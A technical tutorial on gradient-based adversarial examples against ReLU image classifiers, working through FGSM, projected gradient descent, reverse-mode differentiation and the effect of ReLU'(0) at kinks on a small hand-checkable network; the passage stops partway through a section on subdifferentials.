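# Gradient-based adversarial examples and the non-differentiability of ReLU networks

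## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the optimisation problem behind them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the usual demonstration, the input is a photograph, and the changed version looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. Most methods for making such pictures compute the input gradient, which is the gradient of the classifier's loss (its measure of error) with respect to the input while the weights stay fixed. They then move each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. Many neural networks complicate this because they contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, whose graph has a corner at zero. A ReLU network is a continuous function made of linear pieces, and its gradient is undefined at the boundaries between pieces and jumps from one piece to the next.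 Gradient-based attacks still succeed against ReLU networks, and when one fails, these boundaries are only one of several possible reasons.

Researchers had fooled linear spam filters by 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients to construct inputs that fooled neural networks. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples". They used the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS to look for the smallest change that would make a network output a label of their choosing, and found a very small one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise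 with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. Those digit classifiers had sigmoid units or no hidden units, so the phenomenon does not depend on ReLU's corner. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that it does not depend on non-linearity either. If every input to a linear score moves by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction, the score changes by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score. From this they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that made a maxout network, a close relative of ReLU networks, misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

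### The classifier

A feed-forward classifier passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function to every component. In a ReLU network that function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs one number per class, the logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_k$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

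$$p_c=\frac{e^{Z_c}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_y .$$

Training adjusts the weights to make $L$ small on labelled examples, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to make $L$ large. The margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, measures the attacker's success more directly, because a negative margin means a wrong prediction.

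A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes:

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2+4),\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_2-1),$$
$$m(x_1,x_2)=u+3v-2.5,\qquad \text{logits }(m,\,0).$$

Suppose the correct class is the one with logit $m$. The other logit is always zero, so $m$ is also the margin. The attack starts at the origin, where $u=4$, $v=0$ and $m=1.5$. The network classifies this point correctly, with a probability of 0.82 on the correct class and a loss of 0.20. At the nearby point $(-1,-0.5)$, $u$ drops to 1.5 and $v$ is still zero, so $m=-1$. The probability of the correct class falls to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and the prediction is wrong.

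### Activation patterns, linear regions and kinks

A ReLU unit is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. The activation pattern at a given input is the list of which units are on. For a fixed pattern, each unit either passes its value through unchanged or contributes nothing, so the network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. The example network has four linear regions.

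| Region | Where it lies | $m$ inside it |
|---|---|---|
| u-only (contains the origin) | $2x_1+x_2>-4$ and $x_2\ge-0.5$ | $2x_1+x_2+1.5$ |
| both-on | $2x_1+x_2>-4$ and $x_2<-0.5$ | $2x_1-5x_2-1.5$ |
| v-only | $2x_1+x_2\le-4$ and $x_2<-0.5$ | $-6x_2-5.5$ |
| both-off | $2x_1+x_2\le-4$ and $x_2\ge-0.5$ | $-2.5$ |

A kink is a point where the function is continuous but has no derivative. Here the kinks form two crossing lines, $2x_1+x_2=-4$ and $x_2=-0.5$. On the line $x_2=-0.5$, the u-only and both-on formulas give the same value of $m$ but different slopes. As $x_2$ decreases, $m$ falls just above the line and rises five times as steeply just below it. The adversarial example at $(-1,-0.5)$ is on this line. In any ReLU network, the output can have a kink only where the input to some unit is zero. A zero input need not produce a kink, because later layers may cancel or discard that unit's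 output.

Authors define "linear region" in different ways. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, which give between three and seven regions for the same small network. Some definitions group inputs by activation pattern and others by the resulting function. The two can differ when, for example, an entire layer outputs zero, because many patterns then produce the same function. The choice does not affect the count for the example network, because the four affine functions in the table are all different. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that regions defined by activation pattern are convex, so the line segment between any two points in a region stays inside it.

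Realistic networks have far more regions. For one hidden layer of $h$ units and $n$ inputs, with the weights in general position, Hanin and Rolnick give the count as $\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{h}{i}$. Two units and two inputs give $1+2+1=4$ regions. A hundred units and 784 inputs, one per pixel of a digit image, give $2^{100}$, which is too many to inspect one by one.

With so many regions, an attack is likely to cross some of them, which bears on Goodfellow's linear account. If a network behaved as one linear function near an input, the input and its adversarial counterpart would share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two lie in different regions, and that the path in the FGSM direction contains markedly more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. However, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner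 (2016) measured the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, for the first 1,000 test images of two datasets, and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings are compatible, though they concern examples from different attacks, because a path can cross many kinks that each bend it a little and still be nearly straight overall. So the strict version of the linear account is false, but a looser version, in which the function is straight enough for gradients to be informative over short distances, is consistent with both findings.

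### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Real attackers often have only black-box access, but evaluators assume white-box access to measure the worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also argue, drawing on cryptography, that a defence is weak if it works only while its design stays secret.

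An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder when there are many classes. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

The attacker also has to keep the perturbation small. The perturbation is the vector $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the input, and researchers measure its size with one of three distances.

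- The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. A limit of 4/255 on a photograph means that no colour value moves by more than four of its 255 steps, though all of them may move.
- The $L_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$.
- The $L_0$ distance is the number of coordinates that change at all, by whatever amount.

None of these matches human perception well, and a real attacker need not respect them. Carlini and colleagues accept that such limits are artificial, but defend them because they are precise enough to support a definite claim and because a classifier that fails against small $L_p$ changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

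### The two forms of the problem

A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size $\varepsilon$ and makes the loss as large as possible within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this the inner maximisation, because training a robust classifier means minimising the same quantity over the weights. A minimum-norm attack sets no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

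$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\arg\max_c Z_c(x+\delta)\ne y .$$

For images, both forms also require every pixel of $x+\delta$ to be between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the two forms as parts of one problem with two competing goals, since a more confident mistake generally requires a larger perturbation.

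Both can be solved exactly for the example network. The budget $L_\infty=1$ is the square in which both coordinates lie between $-1$ and $1$. The input to $u$ is at least 1 everywhere in this square, so $u$ is always on and the square overlaps only the u-only and both-on regions. In both regions $m$ falls as $x_1$ falls, so the worst point lies on the edge $x_1=-1$. Along that edge $m$ decreases until $x_2$ reaches $-0.5$ and then rises, so the lowest margin in the budget is $m=-1$, at $(-1,-0.5)$. This point is an adversarial example and lies on a kink.

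The minimum-norm solution depends on the distance used. In $L_\infty$ the nearest tie is at $(-0.5,-0.5)$, 0.5 from the origin, and a slightly lower $x_1$ flips the prediction. In $L_2$ the nearest tie is at $(-0.6,-0.3)$, about 0.67 from the origin. In $L_0$ it is enough to change one coordinate, $x_1$, to a value below $-0.75$. No change to $x_2$ alone flips the prediction.

The forms are linked through robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. Given the minimum distance for every test image, the true robust accuracy at any budget $\varepsilon$ would be the share of images whose distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$, because the curves of two classifiers can cross. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled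 photographs, they found that moving the $L_\infty$ budget away from the usual reference value shifted all ten models in their comparison by at least two places in the ranking.

The fixed-budget form maximises the loss, but the aim of the attack is to change the prediction. With two classes this makes no difference, because cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls. With three classes it can. For example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the correct class first, give a loss of 0.92 and a correct prediction, while probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a lower loss, 0.80, and a wrong prediction. An attack that maximised the loss perfectly could therefore settle on the first point and miss the adversarial example at the second.

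### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

One adversarial example proves that a classifier is vulnerable at a given input and budget. Proving that it is not vulnerable requires ruling out every point within the budget, and an attack checks only a few of them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. In the example network, adversarial points fill 7.5% of the square around the origin, so ten random points in the square would all miss them about 46% of the time.

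Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried against it. Smaller gaps between attacks are still routine. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images with two attacks, both at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps and returns to the budget whenever it strays outside, while AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. One classifier scores 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed an existing adversarial example for at least 60 of the images. AutoAttack may also have missed some.

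Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and every distance that a minimum-norm attack returns is at least as large as the true minimum. Differing uses of the term "robust accuracy" can obscure this. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Mądry and colleagues popularised it as a name for accuracy under a particular PGD attack, so its value depends on the attack's settings. Scionis and colleagues define it over all perturbations within the budget, which no attack can measure directly. They also point out that one cannot tell from a high AutoAttack score alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. One systematic cause of a weak attack is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist.

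A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. For the example network, a few lines of algebra show that no $L_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the prediction. Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that such proofs were often computationally infeasible even for modestly sized networks. A successful proof covers only the specific inputs checked.

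## Computing the input gradient and attacking with it

An attacker who cannot check every point within the budget needs a way to choose which to try. The input gradient gives a direction in which the loss rises, and computing it takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice. Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX compute it by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation. Training uses the same procedure but takes the gradient with respect to the weights.

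### Reverse-mode automatic differentiation

*Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) treats a network as a chain of operations, each with a known Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole chain is the product of these Jacobians, and a program can multiply them starting from either end. Forward mode starts at the input and carries a matrix along as the network runs. Reverse mode starts at the loss, which is a single number, so the running product is always a vector and each multiplication takes far less computation.

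Reverse mode has three steps.

1. In the forward pass, the program runs the network from input to loss and stores the intermediate values.
2. It sets the derivative of the loss with respect to itself to 1.
3. In the backward pass, it visits the operations in reverse order and multiplies the vector it holds by the Jacobian of each. At a layer with weight matrix $W$, this means multiplying by the transpose of $W$. At a ReLU layer, it means keeping the entries for units that are on and setting the entries for units that are off to zero.

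Let $a=2x_1+x_2+4$ and $b=-2x_2-1$ be the inputs to the two ReLU units in the example network. At the origin, the forward pass fills in the second column of this table from the bottom up, and the backward pass fills in the third from the top down.

| Quantity | Forward value | Derivative of $L$ | How the backward pass gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 1.5 | $-0.182$ | $-(1-p)$, where $p=0.818$ is the probability of the correct class |
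| $v$ | 0 | $-0.547$ | $3\times(-0.182)$ |
| $u$ | 4 | $-0.182$ | $1\times(-0.182)$ |
| $b$ | $-1$ | 0 | $v$ is off, so multiply by 0 |
| $a$ | 4 | $-0.182$ | $u$ is on, so multiply by 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $-0.182$ | $1\times(-0.182)+(-2)\times 0$ |
| $x_1$ | 0 | $-0.365$ | $2\times(-0.182)+0\times 0$ |

The input gradient is therefore about $-0.182\times(2,1)$. The vector $(2,1)$ is the gradient of $m$, and its entries are the coefficients of the affine formula for the u-only region. The factor $-0.182$ comes from the cross-entropy loss. With more classes, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, give the gradient as

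$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x Z_y+\sum_{c\neq y}p_c\,\nabla_x Z_c .$$

Moving the input along this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises each wrong logit in proportion to the probability of its class. In the example, the only wrong logit is constant, so the sum of the wrong logits' gradient terms is zero.

As the row for $b$ shows, the loss would fall steeply if $v$ rose, but the backward pass multiplies $v$'s contribution by zero because $v$ is off. The resulting gradient describes only the region that contains the input, not the region on the other side of the kink.

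### Cost, and the difference between inputs and weights

The backward pass multiplies by the same matrices as the forward pass, so the two need about the same amount of arithmetic. The alternative is to change each input value slightly in turn and measure how the loss changes. In its simplest form, this takes two runs of the network per input value, by Scardapane's count, or about 300,000 runs for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Reverse mode is faster but uses more memory, because it must keep the intermediate values until the backward pass has used them. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of these values and recomputing the rest, which takes extra computation.

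Training and attacking share the vector that travels backwards, and they differ in what they multiply it by. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output of a layer $Wx+b$, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=g\,x^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=W^{\top}g .$$

The gradient with respect to a layer's weights depends on the layer's input, while the gradient with respect to its input depends on the weights. At the origin both inputs are zero, so every first-layer weight has a derivative of zero and a training step would not change those weights, but the input gradient is not zero. An attack needs the last multiplication of the backward pass, from the first layer back to the pixels, which training can omit, but it doesn't need the weight gradients. Training also sums the weight gradients over all images in a batch. Each image keeps its own input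 gradient as long as the network processes the images independently, so one backward pass computes the input gradients for the whole batch.

### The fast gradient sign method

Let $g$ now stand for the input gradient at $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is close to its linear approximation:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

The attacker wants the $\delta$ within the budget that makes the sum as large as possible. Under an $L_\infty$ budget each $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ whatever the others do, so each term has its own best choice: $\varepsilon$ if $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ if it is negative. The size of $g_i$ affects how much the attacker gains from that coordinate, but not where the coordinate should go. This gives FGSM:

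$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \text{predicted gain}=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i| .$$

Under an $L_2$ budget the coordinates share a single allowance, and a large change to one leaves less for the others. The sum equals $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. It is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient, so

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \text{predicted gain}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 .$$

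At the origin of the example network, both entries of the loss gradient are negative, so FGSM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4 moves to $(-0.4,-0.4)$. The gradient of $m$ predicts a margin of $1.5-0.4\times(2+1)=0.3$ there. Running the network at that point gives $u=2.8$, $v=0$ and $m=0.3$. The prediction is exact because the origin and the new point lie in the same linear region. With the same budget in $L_2$, the step ends at about $(-0.36,-0.18)$ and the margin falls only to 0.61.

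Even though this FGSM step crosses no kink, the linear prediction of the loss is less accurate than that of the margin. It gives 0.42 instead of the true 0.55 because cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits. With two classes this error is harmless, since the loss still rises exactly when the margin falls. For an $L_\infty$ budget above 0.5, the step crosses a kink and the linear prediction of the margin fails too.

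A linear classifier has no kinks, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, where it finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate of their logistic regression model for distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM has no such guarantee on deep networks, but it still made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87% of altered photographs from a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Researchers now use FGSM mainly as a minimum test. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a model that fails against it cannot count as robust in any meaningful sense.

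### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget in one step, based on the gradient at the starting point. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) finds that its perturbations are similar to those of a seven-step attack at small budgets. As the budget grows, the perturbations diverge and FGSM becomes the weaker attack. For a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

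That multi-step attack is PGD. For an $L_\infty$ budget each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. The name says descent although the loss rises, because the method descends on the negative of the loss. For $L_\infty$ the projection simply clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. For $L_2$ the step follows the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shortens $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if it has grown longer. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) sets out both versions and notes that a single $L_\infty$ step with $\alpha=\varepsilon$ is FGSM.

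On the example network, with a budget of 0.4 and a step size of 0.1, PGD moves from the origin to $(-0.4,-0.4)$ in four steps. The fifth step goes to $(-0.5,-0.5)$, and the projection brings it back. PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient of $m$ is the same along the whole path. Extra steps help only when the direction of the gradient changes between the start and the edge of the budget.

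The step size has to suit the number of steps. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses 40 steps of $\varepsilon/40$ when PGD starts at the original image, which is just enough to reach the edge of the $\varepsilon$-ball. With a random start it doubles the step size, because a pixel that starts at one edge must travel $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other. A poorly chosen step size can make PGD weaker than FGSM, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports for cybersecurity classifiers. With ten steps, PGD grew stronger as the step size rose, and overtook FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 and above. Ten steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.1, even when the budget is larger.

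Random restarts address a different weakness, which is that PGD's starting point determines which local maximum it reaches. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes this with basins of attraction. The chance that one randomly started run succeeds is the share of starting points in the budget from which PGD climbs to an adversarial example. If that share is 10%, 20 independent runs have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The paper used an exact solver to find which digit images had adversarial examples within the budget, and PGD failed on more of these images when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget.

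Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so 20 restarts of 100 steps need 2,000 of each per image. Attacks differ in how many passes an iteration takes, so Cinà and colleagues give them equal budgets of passes, not iterations, in AttackBench. Much of the computation goes to images on which PGD never succeeds. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), Doldo, Everett and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps against 12 robust models. The median successful attack took two or three steps. When the attack failed, PGD often returned to a point it had already visited. With a fixed step size, the next point depends only on the current one, so PGD will repeat the same cycle forever once it revisits a point. Stopping at a repeated point left every measured accuracy unchanged and cut the number of steps by as much as 96%, though it saved almost nothing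 on two models.

### The first-order conjecture

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima within the budget, and an attack that stops at a poor one is weaker than it could be. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10. They tested both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on adversarial examples. The runs ended at many different points, which were about as far apart as random points in the budget, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. Yet for any one image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range, with no outliers.

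From this they conjectured that a first-order attack, meaning one that uses only input gradients of the loss, "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". If they are right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, but argued that these would be hard to reach with first-order methods.

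Ten images is a small sample, and their other measurements show that a single run of PGD can miss adversarial examples. Their PGD-trained MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy under one 40-step run at a budget of 0.3, but 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The shorter attack therefore missed adversarial examples for about 390 of the 10,000 test images. This can happen even when runs end at similar losses. With two classes, the prediction changes at a loss of 0.693, so of two runs that end at 0.68 and 0.70, only the second causes a misclassification.

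### Whether the sign throws away useful information

PGD under $L_\infty$ uses only part of what the backward pass returns, because it keeps the sign of each entry and discards the size. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign because it makes the step size easier to set. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) objects that this restricts the attack to a few directions, eight in the case of two inputs, and may produce weaker adversarial examples. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) measures the loss of direction by the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. When no entry of the gradient is zero, the cosine of that angle is

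$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. For the example gradient this is $3/\sqrt{10}$, an angle of about 18 degrees. If the entries of a large gradient follow a bell curve, the angle is about 37 degrees.

The sign vector is the exact solution to the linearised problem under an $L_\infty$ budget, even when it makes a wide angle with the gradient. In the example, the longest step along the raw gradient that fits a budget of 0.4 goes to $(-0.4,-0.2)$ and leaves a margin of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for FGSM. The raw gradient can help only in an attack with several steps, where the gradient changes between steps and a coordinate moved far at one point may need to move back later.

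Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, first tested PGD with the sign operation removed and nothing else changed. This weakened the attack. After seven steps against a robust CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 44.54%, compared with 43.19% for ordinary PGD. Without the sign operation, only 59% of pixel values reached the edge of the perturbation budget, compared with 87% with it.

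They partly blame the clipping. Suppose a pixel's budget is 0.4 and its first two raw steps are $+1.0$ and $-0.1$. Clipping after each step takes the pixel to 0.4 and then to 0.3, so a weak second signal partly undoes a strong first one. Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped running total and clips only the copy fed to the network. The total goes to 1.0 and then 0.9, and the pixel stays at 0.4. RGD reduced accuracy to 42.88%.

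They also give a theorem for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, which they interpret as showing that larger changes in the perturbation increase the loss more. But the theorem only sets an upper bound on the increase, so a large change might not increase the loss at all.

The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes RGD as consistently better than PGD, but the advantage is small. Across the 19 combinations of model and budget that Yang and colleagues tested with seven steps, RGD lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 1.15 percentage points more than signed PGD, and by less than half a point more in 16 of them. On the robust CIFAR-10 model, the gap shrank from 5 points after two steps to 0.3 after seven. Doldo and colleagues likewise describe attacks without the sign as roughly equal to PGD once they run for long enough. Discarding the gradient's magnitudes therefore weakens a short attack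 but has little effect on a long one.

### Later evidence on the conjecture

Using 1,000 steps of fixed size, Doldo and colleagues got scores close to those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the stronger AutoAttack. The difference was under 1 point for four of five ImageNet models, at most 3 points on CIFAR-10 and at most 7 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. This supports the conjecture fairly well on ImageNet and less well on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet result may not hold for every model or PGD setting, since another group measured a six-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack for one ImageNet classifier at the same budget.

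Croce and Hein found evidence against the conjecture in its literal form. They attacked Mądry's own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks using PGD with momentum, and at each of the seven fixed step sizes they tried, the loss levelled off lower than with their Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. Both attacks are first-order, so PGD does not always reach the best maxima that gradients can find. The practical difference was modest, as average robust accuracy under cross-entropy across 43 models was 54.00% with Auto-PGD and 54.84% with the best fixed-step version. Doldo and colleagues report the opposite ranking on five of the seven CIFAR models they compared, with fixed-step PGD ahead by 7 to 11 points on four of them. Gaps that large between two attacks on the same loss may come from the set-up. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) shows that implementation alone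 can matter a great deal. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD's optimality score, which measures how close an attack comes to the best result of all tested attacks combined, was 90.9% with one software library and 26% with another.

The most serious challenge concerns the loss that PGD maximises. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that also takes signed gradient steps but changes its loss along the way, first lowering the probability of the correct class and then raising that of the most probable wrong class. With 500 steps for each attack and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it fooled ResNet-34, a common image classifier, about 5 percentage points more often than PGD on average on each of three image datasets.

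PGD raised the loss even when it failed to change the prediction. With more than two classes, an input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one and still be classified correctly. For one image, PGD reached a cross-entropy of 1.196 without changing the prediction, while another attack changed it at a loss of 1.057. On the CIFAR-10 images where PGD failed against a ResNet-18 and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded, the points PGD found had a higher loss, by 0.105 on average.

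These failures are compatible with the conjecture's claim that first-order attacks will not find much higher losses than PGD, since PGD's losses were already higher. They contradict its conclusion that a network robust to PGD is robust to all first-order attacks, because an attack can follow the gradient of a different loss. How much PGD overestimates robustness also depends on the defence. On CIFAR-10, the new attack gained 2.2 points over PGD against a ResNet-34 trained by Mądry's method, and about 6 points against each of three later variants of that training. PGD accuracy therefore overstates the robustness of those three variants relative to the original.

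## What automatic differentiation returns where ReLU has no derivative

PGD needs an input gradient at every step, but a ReLU network has none at a kink. Automatic differentiation still returns a vector there, with no warning. The backward pass multiplies by the slope of each ReLU, so the software needs a set value for that slope when the ReLU's input is exactly zero. This value is usually written $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ and is shortened to $s$ in the formulas below. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all set it to 0, as Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) note in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*.

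### A PGD attack that lands on a kink

The choice can decide whether an attack succeeds. Take the example network, an $L_\infty$ budget of 1 and a step size of 0.5. At the origin the gradient of the margin $m$ is $(2,1)$, so the first step lowers both coordinates by 0.5 and arrives at $(-0.5,-0.5)$. The input to the second ReLU is now $-2(-0.5)-1=0$, exactly on its corner. The backward pass gives

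$$\nabla m=(2,\;1+3\cdot s\cdot(-2))=(2,\;1-6s),$$

which is $(2,1)$ when $s=0$ and $(2,-5)$ when $s=1$. PGD moves against the sign of this vector, and the two runs separate.

| Step | Point and margin with $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)=0$ | Point and margin with $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,0)$, 1.5 | $(0,0)$, 1.5 |
| 1 | $(-0.5,-0.5)$, 0 | $(-0.5,-0.5)$, 0 |
| 2 | $(-1,-1)$, 1.5 | $(-1,0)$, $-0.5$ |
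| 3 | $(-1,-0.5)$, $-1$ | $(-1,-0.5)$, $-1$ |
| 4 | $(-1,-1)$, 1.5 | $(-1,0)$, $-0.5$ |

With the standard setting, the second step undoes the first step's progress, while with the other setting it finds an adversarial example. At step 3 both runs reach the worst point in the budget, which is also on a kink, and from there each alternates between two points. An evaluator who checks only the final point after an even number of steps would record the network as robust under the standard setting and fooled under the other, but one who checks the point after every step would find an adversarial example under both.

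Setting $\mathrm{ReLU}'(0)$ to 0 or 1 makes PGD behave as if its first step had stopped slightly to one side of the kink or the other, so neither gradient is a software error. A first step of 0.49 stops just short of the kink, at a point where the true gradient is $(2,1)$, and the second step raises the margin to 1.44. A first step of 0.51 stops just past the kink, at a point where the true gradient is $(2,-5)$, and the second step succeeds.

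### Subgradients and the Clarke subdifferential

Mathematicians have ways to say which vectors are acceptable stand-ins for a missing gradient. The oldest applies to convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. A subgradient of a convex function $f$ at $x$ is a vector $g$ for which

$$f(y)\ge f(x)+g\cdot(y-x)\quad\text{for every }y .$$

In one dimension, a subgradient at $x$ is the slope of a line that touches the graph at $x$ and stays on or below it everywhere. For ReLU at zero, any slope from 0 to 1, inclusive, qualifies.

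The loss of a neural network is not convex in general, and a non-convex function may have no subgradient at a kink. The function $-|x|$ has none at zero, because every line through its peak rises above the graph on one side. Frank Clarke replaced the condition on the whole graph with one that looks only at nearby points. The Clarke subdifferential, in the form that Traoré (2026) gives in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, is

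$$\partial^c f(x)=\mathrm{conv}\Big\{\lim_{k\to\infty}\nabla f(x_k)\;:\;x_k\to x,\ f\text{ differentiable at each }x_k\Big\}.$$

The set contains the limits of gradients at points approaching $x$, along with all weighted averages of those limits, which "conv" adds. For ReLU at zero this is again the interval from 0 to 1, and for $-|x|$ at zero it is the interval from $-1$ to 1. Where the gradient exists and varies continuously, the set contains only that gradient. At $(-0.5,-0.5)$ in the example network, the set is the line segment from $(2,1)$ to $(2,-5)$, and every choice of $s$ between 0 and 1 gives a point on this segment.

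A vector in the Clarke subdifferential can still be a poor guide for an attack. At $(-0.5,-0.5)$ the vector $(2,1)$ predicts that the margin will fall by 3 for each unit that both coordinates decrease. The margin instead rises by 3 per unit, because the step enters the region where the gradient is $(2,-5)$. The vector $(2,-5)$ predicts a fall of 7 for each unit that the first coordinate decreases and the second increases, but the true fall is 1. With $s=1/6$ the gradient would be $(2,0)$, and a single step would reach the worst point. That value suits these weights, and another network would need a different one.

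### Two programs for one function

In the example network automatic differentiation at least returned a vector from the Clarke subdifferential. It does not always do so, because the chain rule fails for Clarke subdifferentials as an equality. The simplest case is a roundabout way of writing the identity function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x .$$

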